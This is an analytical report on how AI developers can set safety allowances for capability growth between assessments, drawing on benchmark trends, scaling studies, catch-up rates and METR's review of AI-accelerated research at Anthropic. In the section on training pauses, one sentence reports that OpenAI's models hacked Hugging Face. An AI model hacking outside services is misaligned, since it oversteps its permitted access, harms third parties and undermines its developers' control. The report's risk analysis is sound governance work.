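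Direct evidence about a 95% allowance accumulates slowly. To show with 95% confidence that growth exceeds the allowance at most 5% of the time, a developer would need growth to stay within it for 59 independent intervals in a row, which would take almost 30 years at two assessments a year. Five such intervals would still be consistent with growth exceeding the allowance 45% of the time. Forecasting several benchmarks at once adds less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, because a single advance, such as reasoning models, can raise scores on all of them.

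Retrodiction, in which a forecasting model "predicts" past years, can supply more results but may test the model on the data used to build it. Kumar and Manning forecast how many AI models would exceed given amounts of training compute, and checked these forecasts against the years 2020 to 2023. All 24 counts fell inside their 90% intervals. They gave a range of 36 to 128 models above 10²³ FLOP by the end of 2023, and the database had 54. But they had fitted their model to data from 2017 to 2023. Four of the intervals ran from zero to zero, and the 2021 count of models above 10²⁴ FLOP equalled the upper limit. Their check against 2024 was closer to a real test because they had left that year out of the fit. They predicted 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and the database had 24, although they had set the size of that year's largest model to its actual value. All these counts concern compute, so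 they cannot test a forecast of capability.

Famous surprises are also a poor measure of the upper tail. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that superforecasters had given this only a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. But these forecasts came from the institute's 2022 tournament, which had 172 questions, and with that many questions even well-calibrated forecasters will see some of their 2% events happen. To judge the upper tail, an evaluator needs every upper limit the forecasters stated in advance, including those that were never exceeded.

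A developer can start such a record by writing down an upper limit for each dangerous-capability test before each assessment. It can then score those limits using the same ratio of harms it used to choose p. With a 95% allowance, each point of growth above the limit counts 19 times as much as each point by which growth falls short of it. An ordinary average error would count both equally and reward a developer for setting its limits near the middle of the range.

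## Whether growth rates transfer between developers and model families

A developer needs years to build a useful record of its own growth, so it may want to use the frontier's rate or another company's instead. The frontier's average rate is a reasonable starting point for a company near the frontier. It is much less useful for predicting the size of that company's next step, or the growth of a company that is catching up.

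### Why the frontier is smoother than one developer's path

The frontier includes models from many developers, so it can rise between one developer's releases when another releases a model. Suppose five developers each release a model every six months, at evenly spaced dates, and every model lands exactly on a trend of 15 points a year. Each developer's score rises 7.5 points every six months, while the frontier rises 1.5 points about every five weeks, but both average 15 points a year.

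Real releases also show that a developer's new model can improve on its predecessor by much more than it raises the frontier. In Epoch AI's June 2026 scores, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 7.3 ECI points above Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it raised the frontier by only 3.0 points because OpenAI had released GPT-5 Pro in the meantime. Meta's Muse Spark scored 21.5 points more than Llama 4 Maverick, released a year earlier, but did not raise the frontier.

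The table covers the main releases that raised each company's best score. The yearly rate uses only the first and last scores in each row.

| Developer | Successive ECI scores | Number of scores | Largest rise | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 147.1 (Apr 2025), 150.0 (Aug), 150.5 (Oct), 154.7 (Dec), 155.9 (Feb 2026), 157.9 (Mar), 161.3 (Apr) | 7 | 4.2 in 2 months | 13.9 |
| Anthropic | 143.1 (May 2025), 144.3 (Aug), 146.9 (Sep), 149.6 (Nov), 155.6 (Feb 2026), 156.3 (Apr), 158.3 (May), 161.0 (Jun) | 8 | 5.9 in 2 months | 17.1 |
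| Google | 144.9 (Mar 2025), 146.2 (Jun), 153.4 (Nov), 155.1 (Feb 2026) | 4 | 7.3 in 5 months | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek | 142.0 (May 2025), 146.6 (Dec), 149.7 (Apr 2026) | 3 | 4.6 in 6 months | 8.5 |
| xAI | 141.1 (Apr 2025), 147.1 (Jul), 148.9 (Apr 2026) | 3 | 6.0 in 3 months | 7.7 |
| Meta | 133.0 (Apr 2025), 154.6 (Apr 2026) | 2 | 21.5 in 12 months | 21.4 |

With so few scores, the rates depend heavily on where each series begins. If Google's series starts two months earlier, with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking at 136.3, its growth rate rises from 11.2 to 17.4 points a year. If Anthropic's starts three months earlier, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its rate falls from 17.1 to 14.9. Meta's two scores are enough to calculate a rate but not to estimate scatter, because a straight line fits any two points exactly.

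Outsiders see only released models. A developer that regularly tests its internal versions would see smaller steps and have more data, so it could estimate its own growth rate better than anyone can from this table. If it tests only at release, its allowance has to cover the whole step from one release to the next. For Google in late 2025, that step was 7.3 points, more than twice what the same release added to the frontier.

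### What model families share

Scaling studies also raise the question of whether a curve fitted to one model family predicts another family's scores. Training compute alone doesn't predict them well. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 and Alibaba released an updated Qwen3 model. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4 took about 100 times as much training compute as the Qwen3 model but scored only 2 points higher. Epoch rates the Grok 4 estimate Speculative, but even if it is 31 times too high, Grok 4 still took about three times as much compute.

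Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, tried to separate what families share from what they don't. They assumed that a few underlying skills account for a model's scores on all benchmarks, and that each skill follows

skill = α + β₁ ln N + β₂ ln D + β₃ (ln N × ln D)

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. All families share the three slopes, β₁ to β₃. Each family has its own α, which measures how efficiently the family turns compute into that skill. α also accounts for differences in data quality and post-training. An S-shaped curve converts a weighted sum of the skills into a score on each benchmark.

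The last term lets extra size help more when a model also has more training data. On two of the benchmarks, scores barely improve with size for the Pythia models, which had little training data, but improve steeply for the Qwen2 models, which had much more. A fit to size alone would give the two families different slopes, even though the difference may come from their data.

To test the method, Maia Polo and colleagues collected results for 30 families on 12 benchmarks. They hid every model in a family except the smallest, fitted the curves to the other families, and predicted the hidden models' scores. Sloth's average errors were similar to or lower than those of simpler methods, including one that gave every family the same curve. The results changed little when they kept the two smallest models, which let another method fit a separate slope to each family. A slope estimated from other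 families can therefore predict scores at least as well as one calculated from two models in the same family.

Predicting a family's performance is harder when no model from it is available, because there is no data from which to estimate its α. Maia Polo and colleagues found that a shared α worked well on some benchmarks, but they say the method's main limitation is that it usually needs at least one model from the family.

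Other studies give less support to shared slopes. Ruan and colleagues let both the slope and the starting level vary between families, and warned that such fits often rest on only three to five models. Ho and colleagues fitted three LLaMA families separately and got different slopes. Some of that difference is probably noise, but a developer can't assume that its next family will have the same slope as its last.

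A developer setting an allowance has already tested its latest model, so it knows its current level. It needs to know how that level will change. In a simplified form of the equation that uses total compute, growth in a skill is

growth = β × ln(growth in compute) + change in α

The developer can borrow β, the shared scaling slope, from other model families and take the growth in compute from its own training plans. Sloth does not predict the change in α, which covers better data and methods. With Ho and colleagues' central estimates and compute growing 5x a year, better data and methods supply about 52% of yearly growth in capability, and extra compute supplies the other 48%. A forecast based only on β and compute would therefore leave out roughly half of the developer's growth.

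Even with the same compute, two developers may improve at different things. Maia Polo and colleagues calculated the best model size and amount of training data for each skill at about 3 × 10²² FLOP. Their fit gives 31 billion parameters and 0.18 trillion tokens for reasoning, and 0.37 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens for knowledge. Both token counts lie at the edge of the range they allowed, so the exact numbers mean little. Still, a company that puts its extra compute into larger models could see reasoning rise faster than one that puts it into more data.

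Post-training has uneven effects too. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, greatly improved instruction following in every model family the researchers plotted, but it improved reasoning in some families and worsened it in others. The researchers therefore treated the tuned and untuned versions of a model as separate families. A developer that overhauls its post-training should also treat the result as a new family, even if the underlying model is the same.

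The method is weakest on tasks similar to those a safety team cares about. For AgentBench, which tests models as agents, Maia Polo and colleagues had to drop the separate α for each family to avoid overfitting (matching the noise in a small dataset). A developer with only three or four results on a cyberattack test would have the same problem.

### Catching up

A company behind the frontier can grow faster than the leaders because it can copy what they have already done. When Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, it went from about 19 months behind the frontier to four. Its earlier model, Llama 4 Maverick, had scored 133.0, below the level the frontier had reached in September 2024, while Muse Spark roughly matched the frontier of December 2025. If Meta had allowed for a year of growth at the frontier's average of 15 points, Muse Spark would have exceeded that allowance by 6.5 points.

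*Catch-up efficiency* is how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. It differs from the efficiency gains that push the frontier forward, for which Ho and colleagues' central estimate was 6x a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Technical Governance Team at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates catch-up efficiency at several score levels on a general capability index from the company Artificial Analysis. For each level, the analyst found the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had needed, then fitted a line to estimate how quickly that minimum fell.

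The median across score levels was 16x a year, and an average using the analyst's own weights was about 60x. A company with a tenth of the leader's training compute could match the leader's current model in about 10 months at 16x, or just under 7 months at 60x.

These estimates are very uncertain. The rates for individual score levels ran from about 2x to 30,000x a year, and some trend lines passed through only two models. The analyst forecast 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 had used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability, which made later models look efficient by comparison. Removing both models reduced the weighted average to 44x but left the median at 16x, and the commenter withdrew the claim that they were driving the results.

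Other objections remain. Later models may have had more training aimed at public benchmarks, and reasoning models use more compute when answering, which measures of training compute exclude. The analysis also tracks the most efficient follower at each date. Like the frontier, this is the best result from many companies, so a typical follower will improve more slowly.

Copying can only take a company as far as the leaders. This gives a rough ceiling on the growth it can get from catching up:

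gap at the last assessment + growth of the frontier during the interval

If a company is 8 points behind the frontier and the frontier rises 7 points in six months, the company could gain 15 points in that time by closing the whole gap, about twice the frontier's average growth. The gain could be larger because of variation in the company's results, or if an advance of its own takes it past the leaders.

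Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute might catch up. Such a company could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or distil the leaders' models by training on their outputs. Epoch doubts that smaller companies will out-invent larger ones, because testing new ideas takes a lot of compute and some methods save more compute at larger scale. Copying helps, but even a company that understood a rival's methods on release day might need three months to train a model with them, while the rival kept improving.

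Epoch considers distillation the most promising of these routes and guesses that it reduces the tenfold disadvantage severalfold without removing it. The evidence is thin. For example, Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training.

Distillation can reduce the compute needed for narrow skills by far more than it does for general capability. When DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, the models needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on a graduate-level science test, and orders of magnitude less on a mathematics test. Dangerous capabilities are often narrow too, so a follower that trains on a leader's solutions to hacking problems could gain much more on a cyber test than on the ECI. It should not rely on an allowance based on its general scores. Leaders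 can limit these gains by withholding their strongest models. Epoch AI also expects followers to need their own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of tasks.

A follower can also buy more compute or hire a rival's researchers. It knows about such decisions months before they affect its test scores, so it can raise its allowance in advance.

### The case for a common growth rate

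AI companies use similar chips, read the same research and hire one another's staff, which should keep their growth rates close. Epoch AI notes that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Ideas and people also move from smaller companies to larger ones, which raises the leaders' growth too.

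Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of an efficiency improvement that all companies share. The *access effect* is that a given performance costs less to reach, so more companies can afford it. The *performance effect* is that each company gets better performance for the same money. If efficiency triples for everyone, a company with ten times its rival's effective compute still has ten times as much. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, both companies then gain the same number of points from the tripling.

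This result depends on the simplifying assumptions that every company has equal access to new methods, spends a constant amount on compute, and uses only the models it trains itself. Secret methods would let a leader pull ahead, while distillation or a sudden increase in spending would let a follower catch up. Pilz and colleagues also expect the leaders' advantage to shrink if performance nears a ceiling, because further efficiency gains would then help the leaders less.

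The best evidence that growth rates stay close is the steady lag of *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, the best open models were on average four months and 8 ECI points behind the best closed models, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about 7 points. The gap therefore widened by about 1 point over the almost two years between the midpoints of the two periods, so the best open models improved only about half a point a year more slowly than the best closed models.

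The four-month figure favors open models because Epoch counts an open model as having caught up if it outscores the closed model in at least 5% of resampled datasets. If the open model's central score has to be higher, the lag rises to six months. That fits the 8-point gap better, since the frontier takes six and a half to seven months to gain 8 points.

Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and that closed companies do not release all their best models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Such an error would not affect growth rates if it stayed constant, but it makes a follower look closer to the frontier than it is, so estimates of how much it could grow by catching up are too low.

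The steady average also combines many companies and several bursts of progress. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1 arrived four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, although it did not fully catch up. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one company pulls ahead with a new method and the others then close the gap. A follower can therefore improve slowly over several assessments and then very quickly by the next.

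DeepSeek's scores in the table rose 8.5 points a year, a little over half the frontier's rate, even though the open-weight group as a whole kept pace. The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. A steady lag on a general index is good evidence that companies' average rates stay similar over several years, but much weaker evidence about one company's growth on one dangerous capability over six months.

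### Partial pooling

A developer can combine its own growth rate with the industry's instead of choosing between them. *Partial pooling* gives each one a weight that depends on how noisy the developer's own record is and how much developers really differ:

pooled rate = w × own rate + (1 − w) × field rate

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

The field rate is the average growth rate across developers. τ is the standard deviation of developers' true growth rates around that average, and s is the standard error of the developer's own estimate. w is close to 1 when growth rates differ greatly between developers or the developer has plenty of data, and close to 0 when the rates are similar or its data are poor.

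Suppose the field average is 15 points a year and τ is 4. A developer with a few scattered results estimates its own rate at 22, with a standard error of 6. Its weight is 16/(16 + 36), or 0.31, and its pooled rate is

0.31 × 22 + 0.69 × 15 ≈ 17.2 points a year

The pooled rate keeps less than a third of the developer's apparent 7-point lead over the field, because an estimate of 22 with so large a standard error could easily be high by chance. If more data reduced the standard error to 3 and the estimate stayed at 22, the weight on the developer's own estimate would rise to 0.64 and the pooled rate to 19.5.

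The pooled rate has a standard error of √(τ²s²/(τ² + s²)), or 3.3 points. A developer with no history has to use the field average, whose uncertainty is the full spread between developers, 4 points. To turn these rates into six-month allowances, suppose also that the random shock in each half-year has a standard deviation of 4 points.

| Evidence used | Estimated rate | 90% interval for the true rate | 95% allowance for six months |
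|---|---|---|---|
| Own record only | 22.0 | 12.1 to 31.9 | 19.2 points |
| Own record and the field | 17.2 | 11.7 to 22.6 | 15.7 |
| Field only (no history) | 15.0 | 8.4 to 21.6 | 14.9 |

The interval for a developer with no history is 13.2 points wide, compared with 10.9 for the pooled estimate. Its allowance is still slightly smaller, because there is no evidence that it grows faster than average. But the developer also doesn't know how large its shocks are. If it assumes a standard deviation of 6 points instead of 4, its allowance rises to 17.9.

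The spread between developers, τ, is hard to estimate from only six companies. Their yearly rates in the earlier table have a standard deviation of about 5.3 points, but part of this is noise in each company's estimate. If the typical standard error were 3.5 points, the true spread would be √(5.3² − 3.5²), or about 4. In the example above, the pooled rate would be 15.7 if τ were 2 and 19.5 if it were 8. A developer should calculate its allowance with several values of τ and be wary of a small one, which can hide real differences between developers.

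Pooling also assumes that the developer is a typical member of the group. A company about to increase its training compute tenfold has good reason to expect faster growth, and averaging would wrongly pull its estimate towards those of companies with no such plans. The company should first adjust for the extra compute, then pool whatever difference remains.

A company behind the frontier needs a similar adjustment for its distance from the leaders. For example, if a company with no history is 8 points behind and expects to close half the gap within six months, it should add 4 points to the 7.5 it would otherwise expect. This raises the 95% allowance in the table from 14.9 to 18.9 points. If the leaders publish their dangerous-capability results, the company can see what models 8 points above its own can do and start preparing safeguards before its next assessment.

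## Developers' own evidence that growth may be speeding up

Growth records for individual developers and for the industry come mostly from a period when people did nearly all AI research. If AI systems have begun to speed up that research, a trend fitted to past growth will underestimate growth over the next six months. Anthropic's policy includes a test for such a speed-up. In November 2026, outside researchers who had seen Anthropic's unpublished data estimated that the company's rate of progress had roughly doubled.

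### The doubled-rate test

Version 3.4 of the policy has a capability threshold for automated research. The threshold is crossed if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Acceleration counts as dramatic if Anthropic observes or expects overall capability to improve at double both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it sustained, over at least three model generations, before AI contributed significantly to its research. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or compute, accounts for much of the increase.

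Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. In the policy's example, effective compute normally grows 9x a year. At double the rate, it would grow 81x (9 times 9) in a year, and 9x instead of 3x in six months. A 6x buffer would last 4.9 months instead of 9.8, which is less than a six-month assessment interval. The 1.5x left in the worst case under Anthropic's first policy would last 1.1 months instead of 2.2, barely enough for a month-long assessment.

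Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough to meet the test. In the economic model Google DeepMind uses, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to research effort raised to the power λ. If λ were 0.5, doubling effort would multiply that rate by only 1.4, and doubling the rate would take four times the effort.

The July revision also excludes cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. If the pace of progress would have halved without AI but AI keeps it constant, Anthropic does not count the threshold as crossed. A growth allowance should not treat this case as a speed-up either, because the allowance depends on total growth over the next interval, whatever the cause.

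### METR's review of Anthropic's records

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to training data, compute records, scores for unreleased models and interviews with employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, had grown at 1.9x their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. METR also considered other evidence and put its overall estimate at about 2x, with a range of 1.3x to 3x.

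Applied to the policy's example of 9x a year, the AECI estimates give the following growth.

| Rate of progress compared with normal | Yearly growth in effective compute | Growth in six months | Months until 4x | Months until 6x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0x | 9x | 3.0x | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| 1.5x (low end) | 27x | 5.2x | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| 1.9x (central) | 65x | 8.1x | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| 2.0x (Anthropic's test) | 81x | 9.0x | 3.8 | 4.9 |
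| 2.8x (high end) | 470x | 21.7x | 2.7 | 3.5 |

Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in its system card (the technical report published with a model) for Claude Opus 5.5, and 1.7x in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three of these models finished training between July and October.

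METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of it to AI, though CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* notes that METR considered this share uncertain. If both central estimates are right, Anthropic would have progressed at only about 1.2x its earlier rate without AI's help.

It is unclear whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it has, in a comment quoted by thezvi. The central estimate of 1.9x is just short of double, but the confidence interval extends well above that. The comparison period is also a problem, because the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many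 of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised the company's own analysis, including where it stands against the policy, in the coming weeks.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration overall. A developer that had based its allowance on that report would have set it too low.

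The result also applies only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, so it has the same limits as METR's time horizons.

### Measures of automated research

Anthropic also publishes an estimate of AI's share of its research work, the R&D Automation Index. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

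Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other work records, which its own models rated. A newer model might rate the same work differently, so some of the rise could come from a change in the model doing the rating. Anthropic could check this by having a single model and some human raters re-rate the records from both February and August.

Even a correct index would not give a growth rate, because the same index value is compatible with different research speeds. Suppose the shares describe how long the work would take without AI, and the tasks are done one after another. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and nothing else changed, research would go 1.35 times as fast. If AI also doubled the speed of the other 64% at AL3 or above, research would go 2.4 times as fast.

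Code output has a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. METR (2026) calculated what an eightfold rise in code output would mean for researchers who had spent half their time coding. With a standard economic formula, their productivity rises by

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times

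If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. It could fall further if AI writes longer code for the same job, or rise if AI also helps with work other than coding.

Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In its own earlier survey, METR (2026) explained that such estimates are likely to be exaggerated, partly because people use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that would not otherwise have been worth doing. If everyone at Anthropic had become 12 times as productive but overall progress were only 1.9 times as fast, the pace of progress would be rising with roughly the fourth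 root of research effort.

Anthropic nevertheless relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees when it concluded, in its February 2026 risk report, that the risk from automated research was low. It did so because most of its tests of autonomous work had saturated. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that such surveys are hard to calibrate, and that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it.

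OpenAI has published less evidence on whether growth is speeding up. It says it is making strong progress towards building an AI researcher by March 2028, but a target date does not show how fast its models are improving now.

### A one-off rise or a faster rate

Todd argued in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026) that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to greatly accelerate progress. Outside estimates put Claude Mythos Preview on the existing ECI trend, although Anthropic's own version of the index gave a different result. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos to human work. Naam interprets the public data from 2026 as a rise in the level of capability without a lasting increase in its growth rate.

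The public record supports Naam. The best ECI score rose less in each of the two half-years to September 2026 than in either of the previous two. Thezvi accepts that public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos followed by normal growth, but argues that Anthropic's internal models rule this out. The internal scores are better evidence for setting Anthropic's allowance. They do not show that other companies have sped up, but other developers should treat them as a reason to check.

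How much growth a developer should allow for before its next assessment depends on whether a recent large gain was a one-time jump or a lasting increase in the rate. Suppose its models normally gain 7.5 points in six months and then gain 15. The developer should expect a gain of about 7.5 points in the next six months if the extra 7.5 came from a single advance, but 15 if the rate has doubled. It cannot tell which of these happened from one six-month interval.

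The rate could also keep rising if AI research can sustain its own acceleration. The estimates that Google DeepMind cites for its model were too uncertain to show whether it can. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the review. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. There is fairly good evidence of a faster rate at Anthropic but much weaker evidence that the rate will keep rising. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, which would help settle the question.

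### How long a doubled rate takes to detect

In the ECI example from the section on noisy trends, the average six-month gain was 8.1 points and the 95% allowance was 16.2. If the rate doubled, the average gain would equal the allowance, and growth would exceed it about half the time instead of one time in 20.

A developer could conclude that growth had accelerated whenever a gain exceeded the same limit. After six months, this test would detect a doubled growth rate only about 50% of the time. If the developer compared total growth with the limits for longer periods, the chance would rise to about 80% after a year and 93% after 18 months. These figures assume that the past average and spread are accurate and that the spread stays the same.

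More frequent tests can help estimate growth if scores scatter around a trend line. Suppose a developer tests internal versions every month and their scores typically fall 2 points from the line. After four tests over three months, the estimated growth rate has a standard error of about 11 points a year, too large to distinguish 15 points a year from 30. After seven tests over six months, the standard error is about 4.5, which is small enough. METR had about a year of data since the acceleration began, including internal models, and its confidence interval still ran from 1.5x to 2.8x.

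Pauses in training make acceleration harder to see. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, notes that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Suppose a developer's rate of progress doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, but it stops training for three months of a six-month period and makes no gains during the pause. It would gain 7.5 points over the six months, the same as at the old rate. A trend fitted to calendar dates would show no acceleration, and growth after the pause would be twice as fast as expected.

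The developer can correct for this by dividing growth by months of active training. But researchers may keep improving their methods during a pause, and those improvements will all appear in the next model. If growth is 15 points a year and about half of it comes from better methods, improvements made during a two-month pause could add about 1.3 points. The developer should add these points to the first allowance after training resumes.

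### Adding acceleration to the allowance

A developer that is unsure whether growth has accelerated can use a mixture of two forecasts. It gives the doubled rate a probability w and the old rate a probability 1 − w, then finds the allowance A for which

(1 − w) × P(growth > A at the old rate) + w × P(growth > A at the doubled rate) = 5%

With the same ECI data and the same spread at both rates, the results are:

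| Probability that the rate has doubled | 95% allowance for six months |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.2 points |
| 10% | 18.8 |
| 25% | 20.6 |
| 50% | 22.3 |
| 100% | 24.3 |

Raising the probability of acceleration from zero to 10% adds 2.6 points to the allowance, while raising it from 50% to 100% adds only 2.0. Even a developer that thinks acceleration unlikely should therefore allow for it. Averaging the two growth rates would add only 0.8 points at 10%, which is too low because most of the very large gains would come from the faster rate. If the spread doubled along with the growth rate, the allowance at 100% would be 32.4 points.

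The developer can update w, the probability it assigns to the doubled rate, after each assessment. If w starts at 25% and the developer then measures a gain of 14 points, w rises to about 50%, because that gain is about three times as likely at the doubled rate as at the old one. The next allowance then rises from 20.6 to 22.3 points.

Alternatively, the developer can commit in advance to shortening the interval if early indicators point to faster growth. If effective compute grows 81x a year, it grows 9x in six months and 3x in three, the same as it previously grew in six. Halving the interval therefore cancels out the average effect of a doubled rate. A false alarm leads to some extra testing, whereas a larger allowance triggers stronger safeguards earlier for as long as it is in force.

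An indicator used to shorten the interval between assessments has to change soon after growth speeds up. METR dates Anthropic's acceleration from October 2025, but Claude still led less than 1% of the company's research in February 2026. A rule that shortened the interval when Claude led 10% of the work would have taken effect at least four months late. Growth in the scores of internal models is a more direct trigger, though a noisy one. A developer could halve the interval when that growth stays above 1.5 times its old rate for three months, without waiting for statistical proof or agreement about the cause.

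Anthropic's current policy has no such rule. Crossing the automated-research threshold would require an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report, but it would not shorten the three to six months between reports. Even with such a rule, the interval could not be shorter than the time an assessment takes. If capability grew too fast for that interval, the developer would have to limit training.
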